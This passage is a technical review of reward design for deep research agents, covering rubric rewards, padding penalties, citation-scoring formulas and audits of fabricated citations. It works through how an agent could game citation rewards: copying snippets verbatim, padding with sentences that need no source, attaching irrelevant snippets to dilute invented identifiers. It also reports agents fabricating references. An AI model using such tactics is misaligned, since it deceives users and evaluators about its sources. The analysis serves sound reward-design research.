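DR Tulu lost most on comprehensiveness, whereas a full inventory without analysis should have lost mainly on depth. Its answer includes a note that it could not retrieve several important items, so the report lacked content as well as analysis. Over all 50 questions, the two agents have the same depth score. The case illustrates analysis well, but it is weak evidence that DeepRubric's training produces more of it.

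### Judging whether the reasoning is sound

Logical criteria, which test reasoning, make up 41.6% of the criteria in DeepRubric's rubrics. But they come without supporting documents, so the judge has nothing to compare the reasoning with.

Suppose a logical criterion requires a conclusion about how audience affects scope. The comparison passage above satisfies it, but so might a passage arguing that SASB reports must be broader because investors care about every social effect while the public cares only about profits. That passage also compares the standards and draws a conclusion. The judge has to know enough about corporate reporting to see that the premises are wrong and mark it down.

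Attaching a document would not fully solve this, because if the document already stated the conclusion, the criterion would only test whether the report repeats a fact. The alternative is to check the premises against sources and then judge whether the conclusion follows from them.

Chen and colleagues do this in the factuality term of Thomson's reward. A judge model splits the report into single claims and compares each with the documents cited in the same paragraph. The term is the average of the following values over all claims:

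| Outcome for a claim | Value |
|---|---|
| The cited evidence supports it | 1 |
| The evidence supports part of it | 0.5 |
| No citation, or no support found | 0.1 |
| The evidence is irrelevant to it | 0.05 |
| The evidence contradicts it | 0 |

On its own, this check would discourage insight. A report with five supported claims and an uncited conclusion of its own would score 5.1/6, or 0.85, and deleting the conclusion would raise the score to 1. Thomson therefore has a second step, in which a judge gives full credit to any claim marked uncited or irrelevant if it follows from one or more claims that have already passed.

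That protects conclusions the facts imply. In the comparison passage, "scope follows from audience" might pass. But the advice that a company should choose its readers first also depends on a view of what reporting is for, so a strict judge could leave it at 0.1. Many conclusions readers want from a report are of this kind.

Wang and colleagues' completeness score covers only whether the required content is present, not whether the analysis is valid. Two judge models agreed fairly well on the completeness checks, with a kappa of 0.71 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The judges agreed too little on general rules for valid argument, so Wang and colleagues left these rules out of the score. Even the completeness checks are less certain than 0.71 suggests, because the two judges' kappa was only 0.49 and 0.43 with the first author, a finance graduate student who made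 300 of the decisions by hand.

### Learning criteria from people's preferences

Readers can often tell which of two reports is more useful without being able to list their criteria in advance. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), from Tencent, Fudan University and Tsinghua University, use readers' choices between pairs of reports to train a model that writes rubrics. For their paper, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, they collected 5,651 questions with two reports each.

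To create the questions, a program linked facts from web pages into a graph, and a language model turned paths through the graph into questions. GPT-5 then reworded them as research requests. The resulting requests can leave little room for insight. For example, a question about the eye colour of the cat breed that inspired the Cheshire Cat became a request to identify the breed and summarize its coat colours, with the typical eye colour for each.

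Several models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Tongyi DeepResearch, wrote candidate reports. Human reviewers and a language model removed reports with evident errors, disorganized citations or facts piled up without coherent reasoning, and kept the two best for each question. At least three of 16 experts, all with a master's degree or higher, then read each pair and chose the better report by majority vote, with no ties allowed.

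Under the guidelines, experts were to count "superficial enumeration without analysis" against a report and not to favour length, elaborate formatting or many citations. The suggested time was 10 to 15 minutes per pair, so three readings of every pair would take about 2,800 to 4,200 hours. Sharma and colleagues spent 2,800 hours on handwritten rubrics for just 101 questions, whereas Lv and colleagues produced a model that can also write rubrics for new questions.

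The rubric generator learns by GRPO, but its rollouts are rubrics instead of reports. Given only the question, it writes eight rubrics, and a judge scores both reports with each one. A rubric's reward is +1 if the report that the experts preferred scores strictly higher, and −1 otherwise, including in a tie. To do well, the generator has to predict from the question what will distinguish a better report from a worse one.

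The reward also includes a language model's rating of the rubric's design, from 0 to 4, and a 1-point penalty if a program cannot parse the rubric. The terms have equal weight, so a rubric that ranks the reports wrongly but gets a design rating of 4 (−1 + 4 = 3) can earn a higher reward than one that ranks them correctly but gets a rating of 1.5 (1 + 1.5 = 2.5). Lv and colleagues therefore also trained versions with only one of the two main terms. The table shows how often each method ranked the preferred report first on questions it had not trained on.

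| Method | Preference accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One general rubric for all questions | 48.78 |
| GPT-5 scores each report directly | 60.28 |
| GPT-5 writes the rubrics | 60.80 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B writes the rubrics, no training | 58.54 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, supervised training on GPT-5's rubrics | 59.58 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, design rating only | 61.50 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert preferences only | 64.81 |
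| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both | 65.68 |

The general rubric did no better than chance. With about 565 test pairs, the standard error is around two points, so the combined reward may not be better than preferences alone. The larger gain, from the design rating to expert preferences, also appeared with the smaller Qwen3-14B (60.98 to 64.63).

Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit on accuracy. The real limit is probably higher, because the generator predicts a majority vote rather than one person's choice. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, so individual experts sided with the majority about 86% of the time, counting their own votes.

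These figures don't measure how well the rubrics detect superficial breadth. The reviewers had already removed reports that listed facts without reasoning, so the experts rarely had to choose between a report like that and one with analysis.

The published example rubric, for a report on common network failures, is more encouraging. Its positive weights total 34. Naming several types of failure is worth 5, while analysing them, explaining causes and symptoms, and giving troubleshooting steps are worth 13 in total. A report that merely lists failures also loses 2 points under a criterion called "Listing Without Analysis". Across all the generated rubrics, 21.9% of criteria carry negative weights, which DeepRubric's verifier discourages. Lv and colleagues also tell the judge to rate only how well a report matches a criterion's description, whether the criterion describes a strength or a flaw.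 This avoids the ambiguity in DR Tulu's prompt, where a judge could give a padded report a 0 and cancel the penalty.

To see whether better rubrics make better agents, the team trained Tongyi DeepResearch with several kinds of rubrics and tested it on DeepResearch Bench. All runs used the same workflow, in which the model updates its notes and draft after every chunk of text it reads.

| Rubric in training | Comprehensiveness | Depth | Instruction-following | Readability | Overall |
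|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no reinforcement learning) | 38.9 | 38.5 | 47.3 | 44.5 | 41.8 |
| General | 40.5 | 39.8 | 48.2 | 45.4 | 42.9 |
| Written by GPT-5 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 43.4 |
| Generator trained on GPT-5's rubrics | 40.5 | 40.9 | 48.2 | 45.7 | 43.4 |
| Generator trained with preferences | 48.3 | 48.1 | 50.7 | 50.8 | 49.3 |

The preference-trained generator's rubrics beat GPT-5's by 5.9 points overall. The lead is largest on depth (8.4 points), followed by comprehensiveness (7.2). We would expect this pattern if the experts' choices reflected good analysis and the generator had learned to write rubrics that reward it.

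The size of the lead is surprising, since the generator was only about five points more accurate than GPT-5 at ranking reports. Each row is a single result without a margin of error. Training with the same generator also helped in a simpler workflow, raising Tongyi from 40.5 to 45.2 and Qwen3-30B-A3B from 35.0 to 41.0, so the direction of the effect looks reliable. However, Lv and colleagues do not give the length of the agents' reports, so some of the gain in comprehensiveness and depth could have come from writing more.

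### Charging for padding

Some rewards directly favor longer reports. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), 5% of the reward for a finished run depends on the report's length and rises linearly up to a cap. The rubric score has a weight of 70%, so each criterion in a rubric of ten equal criteria contributes 0.07. Lengthening a report to the cap can add 0.05, about 70% as much as satisfying one criterion. Once every report in a group has reached the cap, the length term no longer affects training.

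ScholarQA-CS2 includes a measure against padding, answer precision, which is meant to fall when parts of an answer don't address the question. An agent that writes very little can score well on this measure because it has few opportunities to stray from the question. The benchmark's overall score is the average of the rubric score, answer precision, citation precision and citation recall. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, ASearcher scored 13.7 on the rubric and 94.0 on answer precision. It gave no citations, so answer precision supplied 23.5 of its 26.9 points overall.

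Apart from Search-R1, every system with a reported figure scored between 89 and 99 on answer precision, so the measure is of little use for ranking them. Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's answer precision from 91.0 to 95.4 and left DeepRubric's almost unchanged (94.2 before, 94.0 after). This is some evidence that training on rubrics did not fill these agents' reports with irrelevant text. But answer precision doesn't detect superficial breadth, because ten one-line mentions can all be relevant.

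Wang and colleagues added padding to finished reports and found no detectable rise in the completeness score, while deleting relevant passages lowered the scores for the affected analyses. Their judge first selects the passages that bear on a question and scores only those, so padding does little to raise the score. The completeness score also doesn't penalize padding for wasting the reader's time.

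Thomson's reward does charge for it. Its terms for deep research and citations are:

| Term | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Covering the points in an expert-written rubric, weighted as required or helpful |
| Understandability | Clear and precise language without convoluted grammar or needless jargon |
| Relevance | Claims that bear on the question |
| Materiality | Sentences that matter to the advice |
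| Tool summarization | Faithful summaries of tool results, focused on the task |
| Tool usage | The share of tool calls that succeed |
| Style | Style choices such as flowing prose instead of bullets or tables |
| Factuality | Claims that the cited evidence supports or that follow from supported claims |
| Citation validity | The share of cited authorities that exist |
| Citation diversity | Citing different authorities instead of repeating one |
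| Citation alignment | Agreement between a written citation and its link |
| Citation format | Correctly formatted citations in the text |

Citation diversity penalizes padding a report with repeated citations of the same easy source. The score is the number of different authorities divided by the sum of the square roots of the number of times the report cites each one. A report that cites three authorities once each and a fourth nine times scores 4/(1 + 1 + 1 + 3), or about 0.67.

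For materiality, a judge reads the whole report and labels every sentence. A sentence is material if removing it would change the advice. Otherwise it is supporting or non-essential. Each label has a weight, and the reward is the average weight over all sentences. With illustrative weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the term works like this:

| Report | Materiality |
|---|---|
| 10 material and 10 supporting sentences | 0.75 |
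| The same report plus 10 non-essential sentences | 0.50 |
| Only the 10 material sentences | 1.00 |

Padding lowers the report's score by a third, as intended, but cutting every supporting sentence raises the score even more. Because the term is an average, any sentence with a weight below the current average lowers it. Definitions and background may well fall below that average, even when some readers need them to follow the advice.

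Testing a report by removing one sentence at a time can also undervalue evidence. If two court decisions independently support a conclusion, removing either one leaves the advice unchanged, so the judge grading the report may treat both as immaterial, even though a careful lawyer would want both.

Completeness should counteract this if the experts' rubric lists the context a reader needs. However, Chen and colleagues use the completeness term in the first stage of reinforcement learning and materiality in the second, where the model carries out whole investigations. The reports do not seem to have suffered, since training on complete legal investigations improved five of the six reported dimensions, with the largest gains in factuality and completeness. But several terms were used at once, so we can't tell from this result what materiality contributed. We also can't tell whether the reports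 kept enough background for a layperson, because a rubric written by legal experts may not require it.

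## Checking whether citations support claims

In the run on CSR reporting, the agent claimed that narrow reports mainly address investors, regulators and creditors, and gave snippet d7607bb2-0 as one of its sources. Judging that citation takes four separate questions:

- Does the source exist? Yes, because the search tool returned it.
- Does it bear on the claim? Yes, because it discusses target audiences.
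- Does it support the claim? No, because it names none of the three groups.
- Did the claim need a source? Yes, because a reader may want to check who uses these reports. A sentence that only announces the next topic would not need one.

Citation precision measures how relevant the cited sources are to their claims. Citation recall measures how well the claims that need a source are supported by the sources they cite. Benchmarks and training rewards calculate them differently, and the calculation determines which faults lower an agent's score.

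### From human raters to an automatic test

The usual standard for support comes from a Google paper, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). It calls a statement s "attributable to identified sources" if a typical reader would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source text. This standard allows simple inferences. In one of the paper's examples, P gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month his first solo album came out (November 1968). A reader can accept that, according to P, he was 25 when the album came out, although his age isn't stated in P.

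The statement has to make sense on its own. A rater can't check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who and when, so they first fill in these details from the context. The standard also fixes a time for each statement, because whether "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true depends on when it is said. It deliberately excludes whether the source is reliable or the statement is true, so an accurate summary of a bad blog post passes.

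Rashkin and colleagues used trained human raters. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated the check in a benchmark called ALCE. It splits an answer into sentences, each of which may cite up to three 100-word passages. ALCE then uses a model called TRUE to check whether the cited passages entail the sentence, meaning the sentence must be true if the passages are.

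ALCE gives a sentence a citation recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and the cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise the sentence gets 0. ALCE treats every sentence as needing a source because Gao and colleagues found that almost all sentences in their models' answers did. That assumption suits short factual answers better than reports with conclusions of their own.

To measure citation precision, ALCE scores each citation separately. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not support the sentence and the other cited passages together still do. A citation scores 0 if it is irrelevant or if its sentence has a recall of 0, and 1 otherwise.

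Suppose the sentence "GRI addresses a broad audience and SASB mainly investors" cites three passages, one each on GRI, SASB and securities law. The GRI and SASB passages each score 1 because both are needed to support the whole sentence. The securities law passage scores 0 because removing it doesn't affect the support, so the sentence's precision is 2/3.

The test can also reject a sensible citation. If the sentence cites both a passage comparing the two standards and the passage on SASB, the SASB passage gets 0 because the comparison is enough on its own. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test overlooks partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives a similar example and argues for checking the smaller claims within a sentence. It also notes that joined passages can be too long for the checking model, which may then miss evidence. In Gao and colleagues' evaluation, ALCE agreed with human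 labels on 85.1% of recall decisions and 77.6% of precision decisions.

They also ran an early test of optimizing for a citation score. ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and a program kept the one with the highest citation recall. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, recall rose from 73.6 to 84.8 and precision from 72.5 to 81.6. Recall was bound to rise because the program selected for it, but human raters also found the citations better. The share of expected short answers that appeared in the text stayed at about 40%, so the selected answers had better citations but were no more complete.

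*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) moved from selecting answers to training on citation rewards, and evaluated the results with ALCE's recall and precision.

### FACT: checking whole web pages

ALCE's passages come from a fixed collection, whereas most deep research agents cite web addresses. DeepResearch Bench therefore has a separate citation measure, FACT, which Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, describe in three steps:

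1. A judge model extracts each statement that has a citation and pairs it with the cited address. If several statements repeat the same fact from the same address, it keeps one.
2. A program downloads the text of each cited page.
3. The judge decides whether the page provides enough evidence for the statement, yes or no.

Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass. The second score, effective citations, is the average number of passing pairs per task. The two scores can rank agents in opposite orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had 94.0% accuracy and 9.8 effective citations per task, while Gemini's deep research agent had 81.4% accuracy and 111.2 effective citations. An agent can raise its accuracy by citing only its safest claims, and it can raise its effective citations by stating many small facts.

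FACT does not check whether an uncited claim needed a source, because the judge only extracts statements that already have one. An agent can therefore improve its accuracy score by removing the citation from a doubtful claim and leaving the claim in. FACT also gives the same "no" whether the cited page is on another subject or falls just short of supporting the statement.

Du and colleagues compared DeepResearch Bench's report-quality scores with the opinions of human experts, but did not do the same for its FACT citation scores. The two sets of scores are separate, and a program removes citation formatting before the judge scores report quality, so a high overall score on the benchmark is not evidence of good citations.

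### DR Tulu's citation reward

DR Tulu cites snippets rather than whole pages, and the text of every snippet is stored under its identifier. Shao and colleagues calculate the citation reward as follows.

First, an extraction step turns the report into a list of claims, each with any identifiers it cites. For each claim with citations, the program joins the cited snippets into one text, and a judge scores recall and precision. Recall is 1 if the text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it supports part of it, and 0 otherwise. Precision is 1 if the text is relevant to the claim and 0 otherwise.

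When a claim has no citations, the judge decides whether it needs one. The claim's recall is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. Its precision is 1 either way.

Each claim c then gets an F1 score from its recall r(c) and precision p(c):

$$f(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c)+p(c)}$$

If both are 0, so is f(c). The reward combines the average F1 over all claims with the share of cited identifiers that resolve, meaning that they exist in the store:

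$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6 \times \text{mean } F_1 + 0.4 \times \text{share of identifiers that resolve}$$

The share counts each identifier once, however often the report uses it, and is 0 for a report without citations. The second part of the formula checks whether sources exist, and the F1 score is meant to cover the other three questions.

Here is a made-up report with four claims:

| Claim | Citation | Recall | Precision | F1 |
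|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRI addresses a broad audience | Snippet says so | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow reports address investors, regulators and creditors | Snippet mentions only investors | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Most large companies now use both standards | None, but needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The choice of audience therefore matters | None, and needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean F1 is 2.67/4, or 0.67. Both identifiers resolve, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80.

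Now suppose the policy invented the second claim's identifier. The store has no text for it, and if the judge gives empty evidence a 0, the claim's F1 falls to 0 and the mean F1 to 0.50. Only one of the two identifiers resolves, so the fraction that resolve is also 0.50. The reward becomes 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.50.

If the judge requires a source for the last claim, a small conclusion, the original report's mean F1 falls to 0.42 and its reward to 0.65. As with Thomson's factuality term, a policy's own conclusions can lower its score, but here the judge can exempt them without tracing them back to supported claims.

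Zhu and colleagues modelled DeepRubric's auxiliary rewards on DR Tulu's and also score citations claim by claim.

### What the formula pays for

The cases below are deductions from the formula, not behaviour that anyone observed in training.

The precision score has very little effect on F1. When recall is 0, F1 is 0 whatever the precision. Precision can therefore change F1 only if the judge decides that the snippets at least partly support a claim but are irrelevant to it, which is close to a contradiction. F1 is in effect recall, with the credit for partial support raised from 0.5 to 0.67.

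Precision also applies to the joined text, so an irrelevant snippet beside a good one may not lower the score. The sentence about GRI and SASB shows how this differs from the other two measures, assuming each treats the sentence as a single claim.

| Sources cited | ALCE recall | ALCE precision | FACT accuracy | DR Tulu F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRI and SASB | 1 | 2/2 | 0/2 | 1 |
| GRI, SASB and securities law | 1 | 2/3 | 0/3 | 1 |
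| Comparison of both standards, and SASB | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| GRI only | 0 | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0.67 |
| Securities law only | 0 | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | no citations | not counted | 0 |

FACT is strictest with the first set of sources, which many readers would consider ideal, because neither page alone supports the whole sentence. DR Tulu's reward handles that case well but gives the same score when the policy adds the source on securities law. Only ALCE distinguishes these two cases, using extra checks for each citation that would add computation to training.

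A claim that needs a source gets an F1 of 0 whether its citation is irrelevant or missing, but the other part of the reward is higher for an irrelevant citation. If every claim in a report needs a source and none has one, the reward is 0. Attaching a single real snippet to any claim raises the reward to 0.4, even if the snippet is unrelated to the claim. Thomson's factuality term, by contrast, scores an irrelevant citation slightly below a missing one.

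Changes to the four-claim report have these effects:

| Change | Mean F1 | Identifiers that resolve | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 2/2 | 0.80 |
| Add an irrelevant snippet to the third claim | 0.67 | 3/3 | 0.80 |
| Find a good source for the third claim | 0.92 | 3/3 | 0.95 |
| Delete the third claim | 0.89 | 2/2 | 0.93 |
| Add four sentences that need no source | 0.83 | 2/2 | 0.90 |
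| Invent the second claim's identifier | 0.50 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Invent it, and add three irrelevant snippets to the first claim | 0.50 | 4/5 | 0.62 |

Finding a source for an unsupported claim may take another search, but it earns only slightly more reward than deleting the claim. Whether the policy does the extra search depends on whether the rubric gives credit for the claim's content. If the claim is false, deleting it is better.

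Sentences that need no source raise the average because each has an F1 of 1. In the extreme case, a report with one well-cited claim and 30 sentences of introduction, transition and summary scores 1.0. Such a report should lose points on the rubric for lack of content, but the citation reward alone would rank it above a report with 28 of its 30 claims fully supported.

In the last row, irrelevant snippets dilute the effect of the invented identifier and recover 0.12 of the lost reward, if the judge still rates the first claim as fully supported. An invented identifier also lowers the reward less in a long report. If it appears beside a good citation, the claim keeps its F1 of 1, and in a report with 40 different identifiers the reward falls by only 0.01.

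Once every report in a group cites only snippets that exist, this part of the reward is the same for all of them, and the policy learns only from differences in how well the citations support the claims.

### Copying the source

Copying a snippet is the surest way to write a claim that it supports. A copied sentence gets full citation recall and precision, whereas a paraphrase might slightly overstate the source, and a judge has more reasons to reject a comparison of two sources. The citation reward therefore favours listing facts over analysing how they connect.

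Gao and colleagues tested this shortcut on ALCE by using the top search result as the answer and citing it as its own source. The citation scores were almost perfect. Only the fluency score revealed the copying, because it fell when the passage was much longer than a human answer. Copying just the first two sentences fixed the length, but the answer then lacked much of the expected content and scored badly on correctness. A research agent might pass both checks, since it can copy from twenty snippets and produce a long text that covers a great deal.

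Shao and colleagues give verbatim copying to maximize citation precision as an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. They leave the citation formula unchanged and use the rubric to penalize copying. During training, a language model compares the policy's reports and can add a criterion with a negative weight when it detects copying. Copying is therefore judged separately from citation support. The two are hard to combine in one score because a copied sentence is supported by its source. But the penalty applies only after a model has detected the copying and written a criterion for it.

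### Off after step 650, on again at step 3,350

Shao and colleagues used a citation reward for the first 650 steps of DR Tulu's reinforcement learning, then turned it off because it had converged, no longer improved performance and slowed training dramatically. The slowdown came from the number of calls to the judge. Each step involves 256 reports, and the finished model gives about 36 citations per answer on ScholarQA-CS2, so two decisions per citation would mean about 18,000 decisions per step.

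Training continued for 2,700 steps without the reward. Citation quality then dropped, so the team turned the reward back on from step 3,350 until training ended at step 4,000. In total, the reward was active for about a third of the run.

A separate experiment seems to point the other way. Shao and colleagues took the model at step 650 and continued training it in two runs with identical settings, one with the citation reward and one without. These are the results at step 1,300:

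| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| HealthBench | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

The run without the citation reward scored 0.6 points higher on average. Shao and colleagues conclude that DR Tulu's gains come from the rubric reward rather than the citation reward.

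That conclusion is reasonable for overall performance between steps 650 and 1,300, but the evidence on citations is weaker. Of these results, only the ScholarQA-CS2 score includes citations. Citation precision and recall are two of its four components, and the comparison doesn't list them separately. A small decline in citation quality without the reward could therefore go unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely. If citation precision and recall had each been five points lower, the rubric score and answer precision would have needed to be a combined 11.2 points higher to produce the reported overall score.

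The two findings are compatible if citation habits fade slowly. Both runs started from a model that had already learned to cite under the reward, and 650 more steps may be too few for it to lose the habit. The main run went more than four times as long without the reward before the team restored it. During that time, the policy still received a small reward for including at least one citation, whether or not the source supported any claim.

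However, Shao and colleagues do not report how far citation quality fell in the main run, and no control run continued to step 4,000 without the reward. Something else, such as the repeated failures of the search tool, could have contributed to the drop. The main run is still the more relevant evidence for a developer planning thousands of steps. It suggests using the citation reward at the start, monitoring citation scores after switching it off, and restoring it when they fall.

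Nobody has tested leaving out the citation reward from the first step of training, when it probably matters most. ScholarQA-CS2 scores rose early even under a general rubric, with the citation reward on. This is consistent with the reward having a large early effect on citations, but doesn't prove it.

Whatever the cause, DR Tulu's citations improved a great deal over the full run. The table shows its citation scores on ScholarQA-CS2 before and after reinforcement learning.

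| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 65.3 | 90.5 | 25.2 |
| Citation recall | 51.6 | 71.6 | 20.0 |

The overall score on ScholarQA-CS2 rose from 72.3 to 88.3. This score is the plain average of four components, and the two citation components account for 11.3 of the 16.0 points gained, or about 70%. The rest came from better content and relevance. The claim that rubrics drive the gains is therefore less convincing for this benchmark than for the others, because so much of the improvement was in citation quality, which the citation reward targets.

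Some of the increase may make up for an earlier loss, since Shao and colleagues found that supervised training on their full dataset had slightly lowered citation scores. But the gain is not just an effect of one judge's preferences, because GPT-4.1-mini judged the citations in training and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them for the benchmark.

### What a snippet leaves out

The training judge compares a claim with text that the policy's own tools returned, so it has the same evidence as the policy and doesn't have to download anything. Storing the text also matters because search results change. When Shao and colleagues sent 100 queries to Google twice, a week apart, the two lists of ten results for each query shared only six on average. A checker that repeated the search would often fail to find the source.

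A snippet of a sentence or two may not represent its page. For example, a snippet might read "Narrow reports serve investors alone", while the page continues "This common view is wrong, because lenders and regulators also depend on them." A report that repeats the snippet would get full marks, even though the page's author argues the opposite. Quotations in DeepMind's GopherCite could mislead in the same way.

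The judge can also miss the page's date, a condition stated earlier in the text, or the fact that the author is summarizing someone else's finding. Any of these can change whether a claim represents the source fairly, even if every word of the claim matches the snippet.

The opposite error occurs when the snippet lacks the evidence but a later paragraph on the page contains it. The judge gives the claim a 0, although a reader could confirm it. This score is defensible as a training signal, because a policy that saw only the snippet had no basis for the claim, but it is too harsh for evaluating the finished report.

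FACT avoids these problems by fetching the page, but this creates others. The download can fail, the page may have changed, and the judge has to find one relevant sentence in a long text. FACT can also credit an agent for evidence the agent never read.

These differences affect comparisons between systems. On ScholarQA-CS2, OpenAI's deep research product has a citation precision of 77.4, against 90.5 for DR Tulu. OpenAI's product cites only web addresses, so the testers downloaded the pages and gave the judge the text, while DR Tulu's citations point to specific snippets. The 13-point gap therefore reflects both citation quality and what the judge had to read, and it isn't clear which system the difference in reading material favors.

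Shao and colleagues also built GeneticDiseasesQA, a set of 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, and measured the proportion of cited claims that the original source fully supports. If only a title is available, the judge is instructed to count the claim as supported when the title suggests that the paper is likely relevant. In such cases the test measures only whether the source appears relevant, not whether it supports the claim.

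One of DR Tulu's printed answers shows how a judge that sees only a source's title could accept a citation as relevant without evidence that it supports the claim. The answer includes the claim that variant catalogues emphasize the need for functional studies of certain variants in the gene CACNA1A. It cites a source titled "Total 90 pathogenic variants reported for Spinocerebellar ataxia type 6", a disease linked to that gene. The title gives a count of known variants but doesn't mention a need for further studies.

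## Fabricated and irrelevant citations

A title that merely sounds right is one of several ways a citation can mislead. Here are five made-up examples from a report on CSR reporting:

- **An invented source.** The agent cites an article called "Audience and Scope in Sustainability Reporting", which nobody ever wrote.
- **A real source it never opened.** The agent cites the GRI standards from memory, although none of its searches returned them.
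- **A real source that is off the point.** The agent cites a snippet on securities law for a claim about who reads SASB reports.
- **A source that says less than the claim.** The source says that many investors use SASB's standards, and the report says that nearly all do.
- **A true citation with contrary evidence left out.** The report says that narrow reporting saves money and cites a study that found this. The agent's searches also returned two studies that found no saving, but the report mentions neither.

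The first two are fabricated because the agent never retrieved the source. An identifier check compares each citation with the stored tool output, while relevance and support checks need a judge to read that output.

| Failure | Identifier check | Relevance check | Support check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Catches it | Has no text to read | Has no text to read |
| Source never opened | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it if the agent remembered correctly |
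| Source off the point | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Source says less | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Contrary evidence left out | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A weaker identifier check, which only tests whether a web address exists, would also miss the unopened source. The support check catches every problem that the relevance check does, but the relevance check helps identify the right fix. An irrelevant citation requires another search, whereas an overstated claim may only need softer wording.

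### What audits have measured

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited public search and research products as they were on 27 August 2025. Of its 303 questions, 168 were on debated issues and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Browser scripts collected the answers and their sources. GPT-5 then split each answer into statements and judged which of the listed pages supported each one.

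| Deep research product | Citation accuracy (%) | Relevant statements without support from any listed source (%) | One-sided answers to debate questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1 | 12.5 | 54.7 |
| YouChat | 72.3 | 74.6 | 63.1 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1 | 90.2 | 94.8 |
| Perplexity | 58.0 | 97.5 | 63.1 |
| Gemini | 50.3 | 53.6 | 80.1 |

Between a fifth and a half of the citations therefore failed. These figures are rough, because the judge's support decisions correlated only moderately (0.62) with human labels on 100 test cases, and the paper's text puts Gemini's accuracy at 40.3% instead of 50.3%. Perplexity's two citation figures are also hard to reconcile. Its average answer had about six citations, of which 58% passed, but only about 0.2 relevant statements with any support. Both figures can be right only if most of the passing citations belonged to statements the judge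 marked as irrelevant to the question.

The audit may also leave out the worst failures. About 15% of the web addresses returned an error because the page was paywalled or unavailable, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded these from the support checks. An invented address also returns an error, so it would not lower a product's citation accuracy.

The last column of the table is this audit's closest measure of omitted evidence. An answer counts as one-sided if it has no statements supporting the position in the question or none opposing it. The questions were leading, for example asking why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, so some answers may have been one-sided because the agent did what the user asked. But the test is lenient, since a single opposing sentence is enough to pass.

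*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) introduces FINDER, a version of DeepResearch Bench in which experts rewrote the 100 tasks with more detailed requirements. Under the FACT procedure, citation accuracy was 66.0% for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research and 57.1% for Gemini, which had scored 81.4% on the original tasks. The open agents with available results scored between 9% and 42%. The team attributes the lower scores to harder prompts, though changes to the products or the cited pages could also have contributed.

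FINDER reports a citation accuracy of only 5.3% for Perplexity, while DeepTRACE reports 58.0%. FINDER also reports that Perplexity had 29.3 supported citations per task, which at 5.3% accuracy would mean more than 500 cited statements in every report. One of FINDER's two figures is probably wrong, or the paper averaged them differently.

The same team sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types, a classification called DEFT. Five language models proposed the categories, and human experts refined them. The most common type was "strategic content fabrication", which means professional-sounding terms, methods or references with no factual basis. It made up 18.95% of all failures, which doesn't mean that 19% of citations were false. The word "strategic" suggests an intention that nobody can establish by reading reports.

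The OPPO team also found that fabrication tended to occur alongside a failure to gather enough information. This may be because agents invent material to fill gaps in their evidence, but that wouldn't explain why they don't report the gaps instead.

### Does training cause false citations?

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether training leads models to invent references. Developers train models to produce answers that evaluators prefer, and evaluators tend to prefer answers that look well sourced. An invented reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model.

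The study used 900 questions on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third asked for well-known sources and a third for real but obscure ones. The last third asked about works that do not exist, so any citation given for them was false.

Twelve open models from three families answered every question. Each family supplied four versions: the base model (trained only to predict text), the model after supervised training, the model after preference training, and the final release. The models answered each question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one stated that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and one asked for a longer answer but did not mention sources.

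This produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. A program looked up the citations in literature and court databases, and a language model with web search reviewed those the program couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricating if at least one of its citations was false. Answers without citations counted as honest.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Fabrication rises with each training stage, most steeply for obscure sources | It rose steeply, but not more so for obscure sources |
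| Asking for citations raises fabrication more in trained models than in base models | Supported, with a difference of 47.8 percentage points |
| A model's internal activations reveal which citations are false | Supported in one small model, but only by a detector trained on citations |
| An evaluator that sees only surface features of citations prefers trained models | Supported in 86% of pairs |

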